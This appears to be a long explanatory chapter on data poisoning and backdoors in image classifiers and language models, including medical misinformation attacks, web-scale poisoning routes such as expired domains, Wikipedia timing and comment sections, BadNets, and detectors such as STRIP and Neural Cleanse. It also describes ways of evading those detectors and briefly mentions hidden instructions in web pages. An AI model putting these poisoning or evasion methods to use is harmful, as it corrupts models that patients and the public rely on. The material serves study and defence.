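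On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 models withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median than the original method with 1,000 models. This result applies to infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible. The method does not protect against Poison Frogs or gradient matching, which don't change labels. For images in general, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) still describes partitioning and voting as the state of the art. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, treating the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as a vote among classes.

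### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy, a technique for protecting the people whose data a model learns from, also limits what a few poisoned examples can do. It requires training to be random in such a way that changing one example barely changes the probability of any outcome. For two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in $m$ examples, and any set $R$ of possible trained models, the strictest form of the definition implies:

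$$\Pr[A(D')\in R]\ \leq\ e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D)\in R]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying the target in the way the attacker wants. Ten poisons can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 50 poisons the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee offers no protection.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's contribution to a training step and adding random noise. The noise also hides much of what the model should learn from clean examples. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues considered differential privacy the only existing defence that could even partly stop gradient matching. Using it to get the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

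## False medical claims in a language model

Patients can ask about vaccines in thousands of different ways, so an attacker who wants a language model to give them false answers can't list the questions in advance. The attacker has to target the whole topic, rather than one input chosen beforehand as in an attack on a single image, while leaving the model's other answers good enough that people keep using it.

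Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so it becomes more likely to repeat a false statement that recurs there. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, inserted it into a public text collection called The Pile, and trained their own models on the altered collection.

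### From 1% of the text to 0.001%

The researchers chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reported that The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. In the first experiments, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. Clinicians then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers about the attacked topics, and also about medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

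The researchers then targeted only the topic of vaccines and used less and less poison. For a model with 4 billion parameters, they replaced 1 million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained false information at the same poison rate, but that figure probably comes from a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters.

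The evidence at this lowest rate is modest. Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. He also lists the use of a single training dataset as a significant limitation.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. This is an extrapolation based on poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, which is 20 million, or 500 per article. The team poisoned only models it had trained itself, although a summary from NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, lists GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 among the models attacked.

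The estimate assumes that a fixed share of poison does a fixed amount of harm. The backdoor experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggest otherwise, since the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with model size. But false claims have to compete with true text on the same topic, as Nightshade's pictures did with ordinary pictures of dogs. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of medical claims in public training data, found some evidence of this competition. How often models repeated unsupported claims correlated more strongly with the share of relevant documents that supported them than with the number that did. This is a correlation across a few models, so it doesn't settle how the attack would scale.

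### Why the benchmarks didn't change

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. These benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so a few extra mistakes on one topic are hard to distinguish from normal variation in scores, as in any test set with few affected inputs. Small models may also score close to guessing on medical exams, in which case their scores could not drop much.

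A lower score wouldn't prove poisoning either, because further training can make a model forget things even when the new text is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) separated the effect of false content from that of further training by training copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on true and false statements in the same format. After training on false statements about capital cities, the model's score on MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 questions, fell by 4.4 points, but it was only 0.3 points below that of the copy trained on true statements. In a similar experiment with a fact about the spleen, the score fell by 8.0 points, and the falsehood accounted for 0.2 of those points.

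### Asking about the claim directly

A tester who suspects a particular false claim can ask the model about it, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, every model answered that there was no evidence of microchips in vaccines. When asked how vaccines contain microchips, two of them, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations.

Even a model's direct answer may not predict how it uses a fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, with 1,000 statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. This procedure picked the false capital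 3% to 21% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

A direct question can also miss harm. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on the false statements had brought the model close to preferring the false capital in these cases, but its answers to the direct question didn't show this.

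Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After further training that included 100 passages from such posts, a model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings about the fires. It did so in 1 of 36 when neutral text replaced the posts in training, and in 3 of 36 when corrected versions did. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that did not mention arson. The count ranged from 2 of 12 answers in one training run to 8 of 12 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

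The models often repeated the story of the arrests without the number 183. A hospital that tested for one invented statistic about a drug could therefore pass a model that still described the drug as dangerous.

### Attacks on a group of inputs

An attack on a whole topic is an example of what Jagielski and colleagues call a subpopulation attack. Their attacker doesn't know the exact training data or the inputs people will later give the model, but has a separate dataset of the same kind. The attack succeeds if the model makes mistakes on inputs from the targeted group that the attacker has never seen.

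The attacker can define the group by known features, such as age and race in photographs of faces, or use a program to find clusters of inputs that a neural network represents similarly. The simplest attack then adds training examples from that group, all with the same wrong label. If the model can distinguish the group from other inputs, it can learn the wrong label for the group without changing its other answers.

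Clusters were usually easier to attack than groups chosen by hand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training data, raised the error rate on a cluster by 74 percentage points. For a model that classified faces by gender, 29 poisoned photographs raised the error rate on one cluster by 50 points. Attacks on film reviews needed more poisoned data. With two poisoned reviews for every clean one in the cluster, the error rate rose by an average of 30 points on the five worst-affected clusters and by at most one point elsewhere.

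Some of the groups were demographic. A model that predicted incomes from census records was 91.4% accurate for Black women whose education had ended with high school, and poisoning reduced this to 76.7%.

An attacker with a fixed list of targets also does better when the targets belong to one subpopulation. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, against sets of 30 images. It changed the classification of 13.4% of the targets when they came from one cluster, and 7.2% when they were random members of a class. A model's predictions on similar inputs tend to change together, so the same poison can affect several targets.

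Existing defences gave inconsistent results. Trim, which repeatedly discards the examples a model fits worst, removed all the damage to one group of faces but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26 points. Once the poison has biased the model's predictions for a group, correctly labelled examples can look mislabelled. Activation clustering found every poisoned face but also discarded a quarter of the training set, and the damage fell only from 22 to 19 points.

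### When the data can't reveal the right answer

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning algorithms can't be defended against these attacks at all. Suppose the data falls into $k$ separate groups and the algorithm assigns one of two labels to each group. It chooses the label that produces fewer errors on that group's training examples and ignores all the others. If group $j$ has $n_j$ examples and there are $n$ in total, the smallest group can't be larger than the average:

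$$\min_j n_j\ \leq\ \frac{n}{k}$$

The attacker copies every example in the smallest group and reverses the labels on the copies. Both labels now appear equally often. An algorithm trained only on this dataset can't distinguish the original half from the copies, because the dataset would be identical if the reversed labels were the true ones. Its choice is no better than random, and one more poisoned example would make it favour the false label.

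With 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups, the attacker needs at most 50 poisoned examples. Real groups vary in size, and attacking a smaller group takes fewer poisoned examples. If one group makes up 1% of a dataset of 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

The proof depends on the algorithm deciding each group separately. Jagielski and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models do this, and suggesting that neural networks may too. Their own experiments only partly fit this assumption. Even when a group had twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, its accuracy never fell to zero, so the networks must have been using something besides a simple majority vote.

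The proof also excludes outside information. A person who knows the right labels could check a sample from each group, although they would need to know which groups to check. Similarly, if half the training documents on a drug describe it as safe and half as dangerous, a pharmacist could tell which half is right, even though counting the documents would not help. Alber and colleagues' poison made up far less than half of the text on its topics, so their attack was not the worst case in the proof. It made harmful answers more frequent, but most answers were still not harmful.

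### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that automatically checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of vetted relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their program identifies the medical terms in an answer, compares the answer's statements with the graph and flags those the graph doesn't support. Because the program checks outputs, it can also catch errors unrelated to poisoning, but it doesn't find the poisoned documents or repair the model. According to NYU Langone's summary, it runs in near-real time on ordinary hardware and works with any model.

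In the team's test, it flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages, but roughly one in five of its warnings was false. Artsi and colleagues report that 81.3% of the flagged passages were harmful, although their F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the two rates, implies a figure closer to 80%.

False warnings would be much more common where harmful answers are rare. If half the passages in the test were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model gave 1,000 answers, ten of them harmful, the program would catch about nine and also flag some 230 harmless answers. Staff who met so many false warnings might stop reading them. The graph also has to be correct and up to date. It might lack a new treatment, and even the medical literature contains advice that later evidence has overturned.

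### Getting text into a training set

Alber and colleagues edited their training data directly, which an outsider can't do. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues first released in 2023, showed that outsiders could poison training data in other ways. An attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset still pointed to, and the researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would have cost $60. Wikipedia's public snapshots also followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time a false edit to enter a snapshot before volunteers removed it. Dataset publishers can counter the first attack by recording a digital fingerprint of each file, and the second by making snapshot times unpredictable.

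Both methods reach only particular sources. Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set, and most of the rest comes from general web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as a way into those crawls. They replaced comments in saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3.

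Comments appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled. When the software converted a page to plain text, an inserted comment survived 71.9% of the time. Only 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for length and repetition, language, and quality. The chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page would end up in the training set was therefore:

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

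That is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues note that this share of a web crawl would exceed Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But that comparison assumes the attacker tries to comment on every page in the crawl. The number of attempts needed for a given amount of poison is a more useful figure. Other research found that 250 poisoned pages were enough for a backdoor, and getting that many into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts.

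A campaign on the scale of Alber and colleagues' experiment would be much harder to carry out through comments. The comments in Graf and colleagues' tests averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 1 million tokens would require 20,000 surviving comments. At the estimated survival rate of 0.13%, that would take about 15 million attempts. Full-length articles on the attacker's own website would be a more natural way to supply that much text, but the estimate doesn't cover them.

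The estimate could be too high or too low. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would waste fewer attempts, because about 4% of comments on those pages survived. But only 23% of those pages let people post without an account, and moderators or spam filters might delete the poison before a crawler arrived. Companies may also filter their data differently from the makers of Dolma 3, and could reduce the risk by removing comments from pages or filtering them separately.

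Some channels for poisoning training data, such as web advertising, don't work. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text written by an advertiser, because the advertisements load separately from the page.

### How long a planted preference lasts

Graf and colleagues also tested whether this kind of text affects a model. They wrote short exchanges favouring one name over another, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and added them to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

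| Model size | Training stage | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Pretraining only | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million | After instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | Pretraining only | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion | After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before any further training, the lowest poison rate had a stronger effect on the largest model than on the smallest. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining differences of two or three points mean little, because each pair of names had only 20 test questions.

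This seems to conflict with the medical study, in which instruction tuning and careful prompting did not undo the harm, according to TechSpot. But clinicians in that study judged whole answers for harmful content, whereas Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences. A shift too small to change which sentence scores higher could still make a false claim appear in some answers. Both studies used models much smaller than those in public use, so how post-training affects planted claims in a commercial chatbot remains unknown.

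Many developers now use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning of a text, and that meaning includes any false claims. Graf and colleagues found that 65.3% of planted preferences survived such rewriting. The unusual strings that backdoor attacks often use as triggers survived much less often. In one test, only 6.7% of the rewritten documents still contained the trigger.

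### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of such poisoning outside a laboratory involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted few readers, which led some researchers to suspect that it was meant to influence AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

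The chatbots in NewsGuard's test may have found the false claims through web searches rather than learned them in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and 56 of the 450 answers in the test linked to the network's articles. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article published long after its training ended. In 2020, Amazon's Alexa similarly gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading web pages.

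In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly in response to narrow questions that reliable sources had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information. Their disinformation rate was much lower than that of NewsGuard, which had built its test around claims the network was known to promote. This suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

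Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the two explanations. The remedy depends on which is correct, because an operator can block a website from search results immediately, whereas a claim learned in training may last until the developer retrains the model. The evidence so far supports retrieval better than poisoning, but companies rarely disclose their training data, so it can't rule out that some of the network's articles have also influenced models through training.

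Even without false claims, a web page can attack a chatbot through hidden instructions that change the chatbot's behaviour when it reads the page. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf.

### When the topic is the trigger

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the subject of a prompt as a possible trigger. By that definition, a model that gives false answers only about vaccines has a backdoor, with any mention of vaccines as the trigger and the misinformation as the payload. Jagielski and colleagues would call this a subpopulation attack, and Tian and Rizoiu describe the false claims they study as misinformation "without triggers".

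The formula for damage doesn't distinguish between these descriptions. Questions about vaccines occur naturally, unlike inputs with an artificial trigger, so the triggered inputs are a subpopulation of the ordinary ones. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because patients will supply the trigger when they ask about vaccines.

A topic is a more limited trigger than an artificial one, such as a secret phrase. An attacker can add the phrase to a question about tax without changing its meaning, but can't do the same with the topic of vaccines. A topic is also much easier for a defender to guess. A hospital can list the subjects on which a false answer would be dangerous and have clinicians check the model's answers on each, whereas nobody can test every possible string of characters.

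## A sticker on a stop sign: BadNets

A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow Post-it note. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network that classified street signs about as well as a normal one, but misclassified most stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed limit signs. BadNets was the first well-known backdoor attack on a neural network.

Gu and colleagues were concerned about developers who don't train their own models. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so developers often paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a trained network. A dishonest supplier can change anything about the training as long as the model passes the client's accuracy test, but the attack mostly needs control of the data. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy and changes its label, then adds the copies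 to the training set and trains the network.

### Handwritten digits

In the first experiments, on MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. One group of attacks made the network read one chosen digit as another whenever the pixel was lit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits. For every pair, the attack success rate was at least 99.91%, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

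Another attack made the network add one to any digit with the trigger, so it labelled a 3 as a 4. This worked on 99.4% of triggered images, while the error rate on clean images went from 0.50% to 0.48%. The network evidently still recognised the digit and then applied a different rule.

A poison rate of 10% was enough to plant the backdoor. Adding more poison made the trigger more reliable but also caused more mistakes on clean images. Later experiments used much less poison. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) planted a similar backdoor with 600 poisoned digits out of 50,000, or 1.2%, and it worked on 99.86% of triggered images.

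### Street signs

Gu and colleagues trained the sign-reading network on 8,612 images of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. In the training images, they pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. They don't give the poison rate.

| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
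|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues consider the backdoored networks' overall accuracy comparable to a normal network's. However, the network backdoored with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate on clean speed limit signs, so a client who checked each kind of sign separately might have become suspicious.

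In BadNets, the researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph doesn't show how well the trigger works from other distances or in other light.

In a second version of the attack, the trigger could cause any wrong answer. The network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a normal network, and its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%. This version is close to an availability attack that the attacker can switch on with a sticker.

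### Retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also retrained their backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a developer might after downloading it. They kept the early layers and trained the final layers from scratch.

| Network retrained for Swedish signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From a normal US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
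| Backdoored, trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger signal amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Three groups of neurons in the last of the early layers responded only to the trigger, and retraining did not change them. The new final layers were trained only on clean signs, so presumably they never learned to ignore a signal from those neurons.

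An attacker can strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights that feed into these neurons, but this requires editing the model directly as well as poisoning its data. The 25% accuracy drop reported in the paper's abstract matches only the version with these weights amplified by a factor of 20. Without amplification, the trigger lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how a backdoored network might reach its victims. In the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source of trained networks, they found one model whose file did not match its published digital fingerprint. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 model pages listed no fingerprint.

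### Why clean accuracy survives

A simple classifier shows how a model can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task. Let $z$ be the brightness of the corner pixel and $x$ the rest of the image, and suppose the classifier computes this score, whose sign determines the class:

$$s=w^\top x+vz$$

In every clean image, $z$ is 0, so the weight $v$ has no effect. If $w^\top x$ always lies between −5 and 5, a $v$ of 6 puts every triggered image in the positive class, because the trigger sets $z$ to 1. The poisoned examples can determine $v$ while the clean ones determine $w$. If some clean images also had a bright corner, training on their correct labels would weaken the backdoor.

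Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general theory in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define a model type's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that it can label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly. They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ triggers at once.

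A linear classifier with $d$ features has a capacity of at least $d-s$ if its ordinary data varies in only $s$ dimensions. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels are dark in every ordinary image, the classifier has room for at least 100 triggers. But if ordinary data fills a convex region and triggered inputs have to stay inside it, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity, because any change to the boundary would mislabel some ordinary inputs.

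Where a backdoor is possible, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples on this order:

$$m=\Omega\left(\frac{\text{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of model is. $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so the poison rate can become tiny as the developer collects more data.

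The theory covers two-class classifiers and assumes that training finds a model that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. It also assumes that the trigger doesn't change an input's true label. A traffic-sign classifier with 90% accuracy probably doesn't meet these conditions, so the theory explains the BadNets results only loosely.

### When one example is enough

The number $m$ can still be large for a flexible model. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough, although it may have to be extreme.

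The attacker chooses a random direction and creates an example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with the label +1. The length of an example is the square root of the sum of its squared features. The victim trains a linear support vector machine without a constant term. As in the attack by Biggio and colleagues, its weights are $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $C$.

Suppose the poison still scored below 1 after training. Its $\alpha$ would then equal $C$, and its score would satisfy:

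$$w^\top x_p\ \geq\ Cr^2-Cn\tau Rr$$

The first term on the right is the poison's effect on its own score. The second is the most that $n$ clean examples could do to lower it, if none is longer than $R$ and none has a cosine similarity with the poison above $\tau$. If $r$ is large enough to make the right-hand side greater than 1, the supposition contradicts itself, so the poison must score at least 1. That happens when:

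$$r>\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $B$ copies of $x_p$ to an input, where no clean input's score exceeds $B$ in absolute value. The clean input contributes at least $-B$ to the total score and the trigger at least $B$, so the total can't be negative and the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

When there are many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most data, which keeps $\tau$ small. But the length the poison needs grows with $n\tau$. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, the cosine similarities all stay below 0.15 with a probability of about 98%. The poison must then be about 150 times as long as the longest clean image, and a filter that removes distant points would easily find it. If the attacker knows a direction at right angles to all clean data, $\tau$ is zero and the poison only has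 to be longer than $1/\sqrt{C}$. The poisoned linear model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

Much shorter poison worked in experiments. On CIFAR-10 and a spam dataset, Peinemann and colleagues used a single poisoned example no longer than the longest clean one, and the models gave every triggered test input the attacker's label. The CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

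The attacker doesn't have to know any individual training example, but does have to know the type of model, the training method and its settings, and the values of $n$, $R$ and $B$. The proof extends to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, of any depth, under stricter conditions:

- The network has no constant terms and its layers are very wide.
- Its weights start at random values, and training changes them only by a limited amount.
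- Training minimises the squared error in infinitely small steps.
- The attacker knows a limit on how fast the trained network's output changes near the poison.

Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a defender would notice the poison.

### Fainter triggers, true labels and real objects

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training images would see stickers and wrong labels. Also in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues instead blended a faint picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole image. When Gao and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty trigger at 70% transparency on CIFAR-10, it worked on 99.98% of images, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 86%.

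Turner, Tsipras and Mądry removed the need for false labels. Their attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, and first alters those images to make their real content harder to recognise, so that the network relies more on the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) also hides the trigger during training. Like Poison Frogs, it uses feature collisions, here between normal-looking images of the target class and triggered images of another class.

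Physical objects can also be triggers. A face-recognition system might identify anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as an employee with access to a secure area. Such a trigger has to work from different angles and in different light, so it is usually visible. But glasses on a face or graffiti on a sign rarely look suspicious.

### Outliers in the training data

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but several methods can find the more common kinds. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) search the training data for poisoned images. These images share a label with clean ones, but their label comes from the trigger rather than from what the image shows, and a trained network tends to exaggerate that difference in its features.

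The defender first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each class, the defender collects the images' features $\phi(x_i)$ from a late layer, subtracts their average $\bar\phi$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

$$a_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)^\top v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. If the defender expects at most 250 poisoned images, they remove 375 from every class. On CIFAR-10, that is about 7.5% of the training data.

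The direction $v$ tends to point from the clean images towards the poison because a distant group adds variation along that line. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the two groups' average features, and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean images if:

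$$\|\Delta\|^2\geq\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the proof's guarantee to hold, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of a class is poisoned, and more than 24 apart if 1% is. The method can still work with smaller gaps.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker added 250 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, about 0.5% of the whole training set. The triggers, which included single pixels, worked on 74% to almost 100% of test images. The method usually left ten or fewer poisoned images, and at most 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class. It failed when they applied it to raw pixels instead of features.

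Hidden triggers break the assumption that poisoned and clean data have different features. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images and used spectral signatures to flag 135 images in it. For most class pairs tested, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the method found almost half of the poisoned images. Researchers are still adapting the method to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the data succeeded 100% of the time.

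### Reconstructing the trigger

A client who buys a finished network usually can't inspect its training data. Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction method from 2019, needs only the network and some clean images. For each class $y$, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network put every image in that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

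The mask $m$ determines how much of each pixel the pattern $p$ covers, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the network $F$ classifies the altered images as $y$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

Making a normal network classify every sign as a speed limit should require a pattern that covers much of the image. In a backdoored network, a pattern about the size of the sticker is enough. The defender therefore compares the smallest pattern that works for each class and suspects any class whose pattern is unusually small.

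This works best for a small, fixed trigger that affects images of every kind. Gao and colleagues cite reports that large triggers, such as the blended Hello Kitty, evade it. The comparison also requires most classes to be clean. On PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, Neural Cleanse worked only when at most 36.9% of the classes had their own triggers. With more backdoors, small patterns are presumably no longer unusual. The search also depends on changing pixels gradually, which can't be done with words, so scanners for language models have to search differently.

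### Blending a live image with others

STRIP, a method from Gao and colleagues, checks images at inference time by blending each one with, say, 100 clean images. The predictions for a clean 8 vary from blend to blend, but if the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the network keeps predicting 7.

STRIP measures this with entropy. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ for blend $n$, the image's score is:

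$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2p_{n,c}$$

The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend. A blend that leaves it evenly divided between two classes adds 1 to the sum, and one that leaves it 99% certain of a single class adds about 0.08. A low score suggests a trigger, because most blends of clean images confuse the network, whereas a trigger makes it confident of one answer. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers agree, so a network that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would also score close to zero.

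The defender has no triggered images to learn from, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues chose one that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. With that threshold, the method missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger, and none of the triggered images in their other tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It also caught the Hello Kitty trigger, since a trigger's size doesn't matter as long as the trigger dominates the blend. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, but checking an image still added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network needed to classify it.

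An attacker can get around STRIP by tying the trigger to certain classes of image. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in which the trigger turned seven classes into "horse". It worked on 98% of images from those classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Blending can weaken such a trigger by mixing in content that it doesn't work on. The scores of triggered and clean images still differed, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that both STRIP and Neural Cleanse appear ineffective against such triggers.

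Spectral signatures may do better here. In tests by Tran and colleagues, each attack used poisoned images from a single class, such as airplanes labelled as birds, and the method still found most of them. But the method requires the training data, which a dishonest supplier is unlikely to hand over.

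## 250 documents and a trigger phrase

In the BadNets experiments on digits, a poison rate of 10% was enough to plant a backdoor. An outsider could not supply a tenth of the text that a language model learns from, because pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The danger from outsiders therefore depends on whether a larger training set requires more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

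### 72 models

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after any prompt that ended with the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could test for it during pretraining. Other payloads are harder to test that early. For example, a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so nobody can tell whether a backdoor would make it stop refusing.

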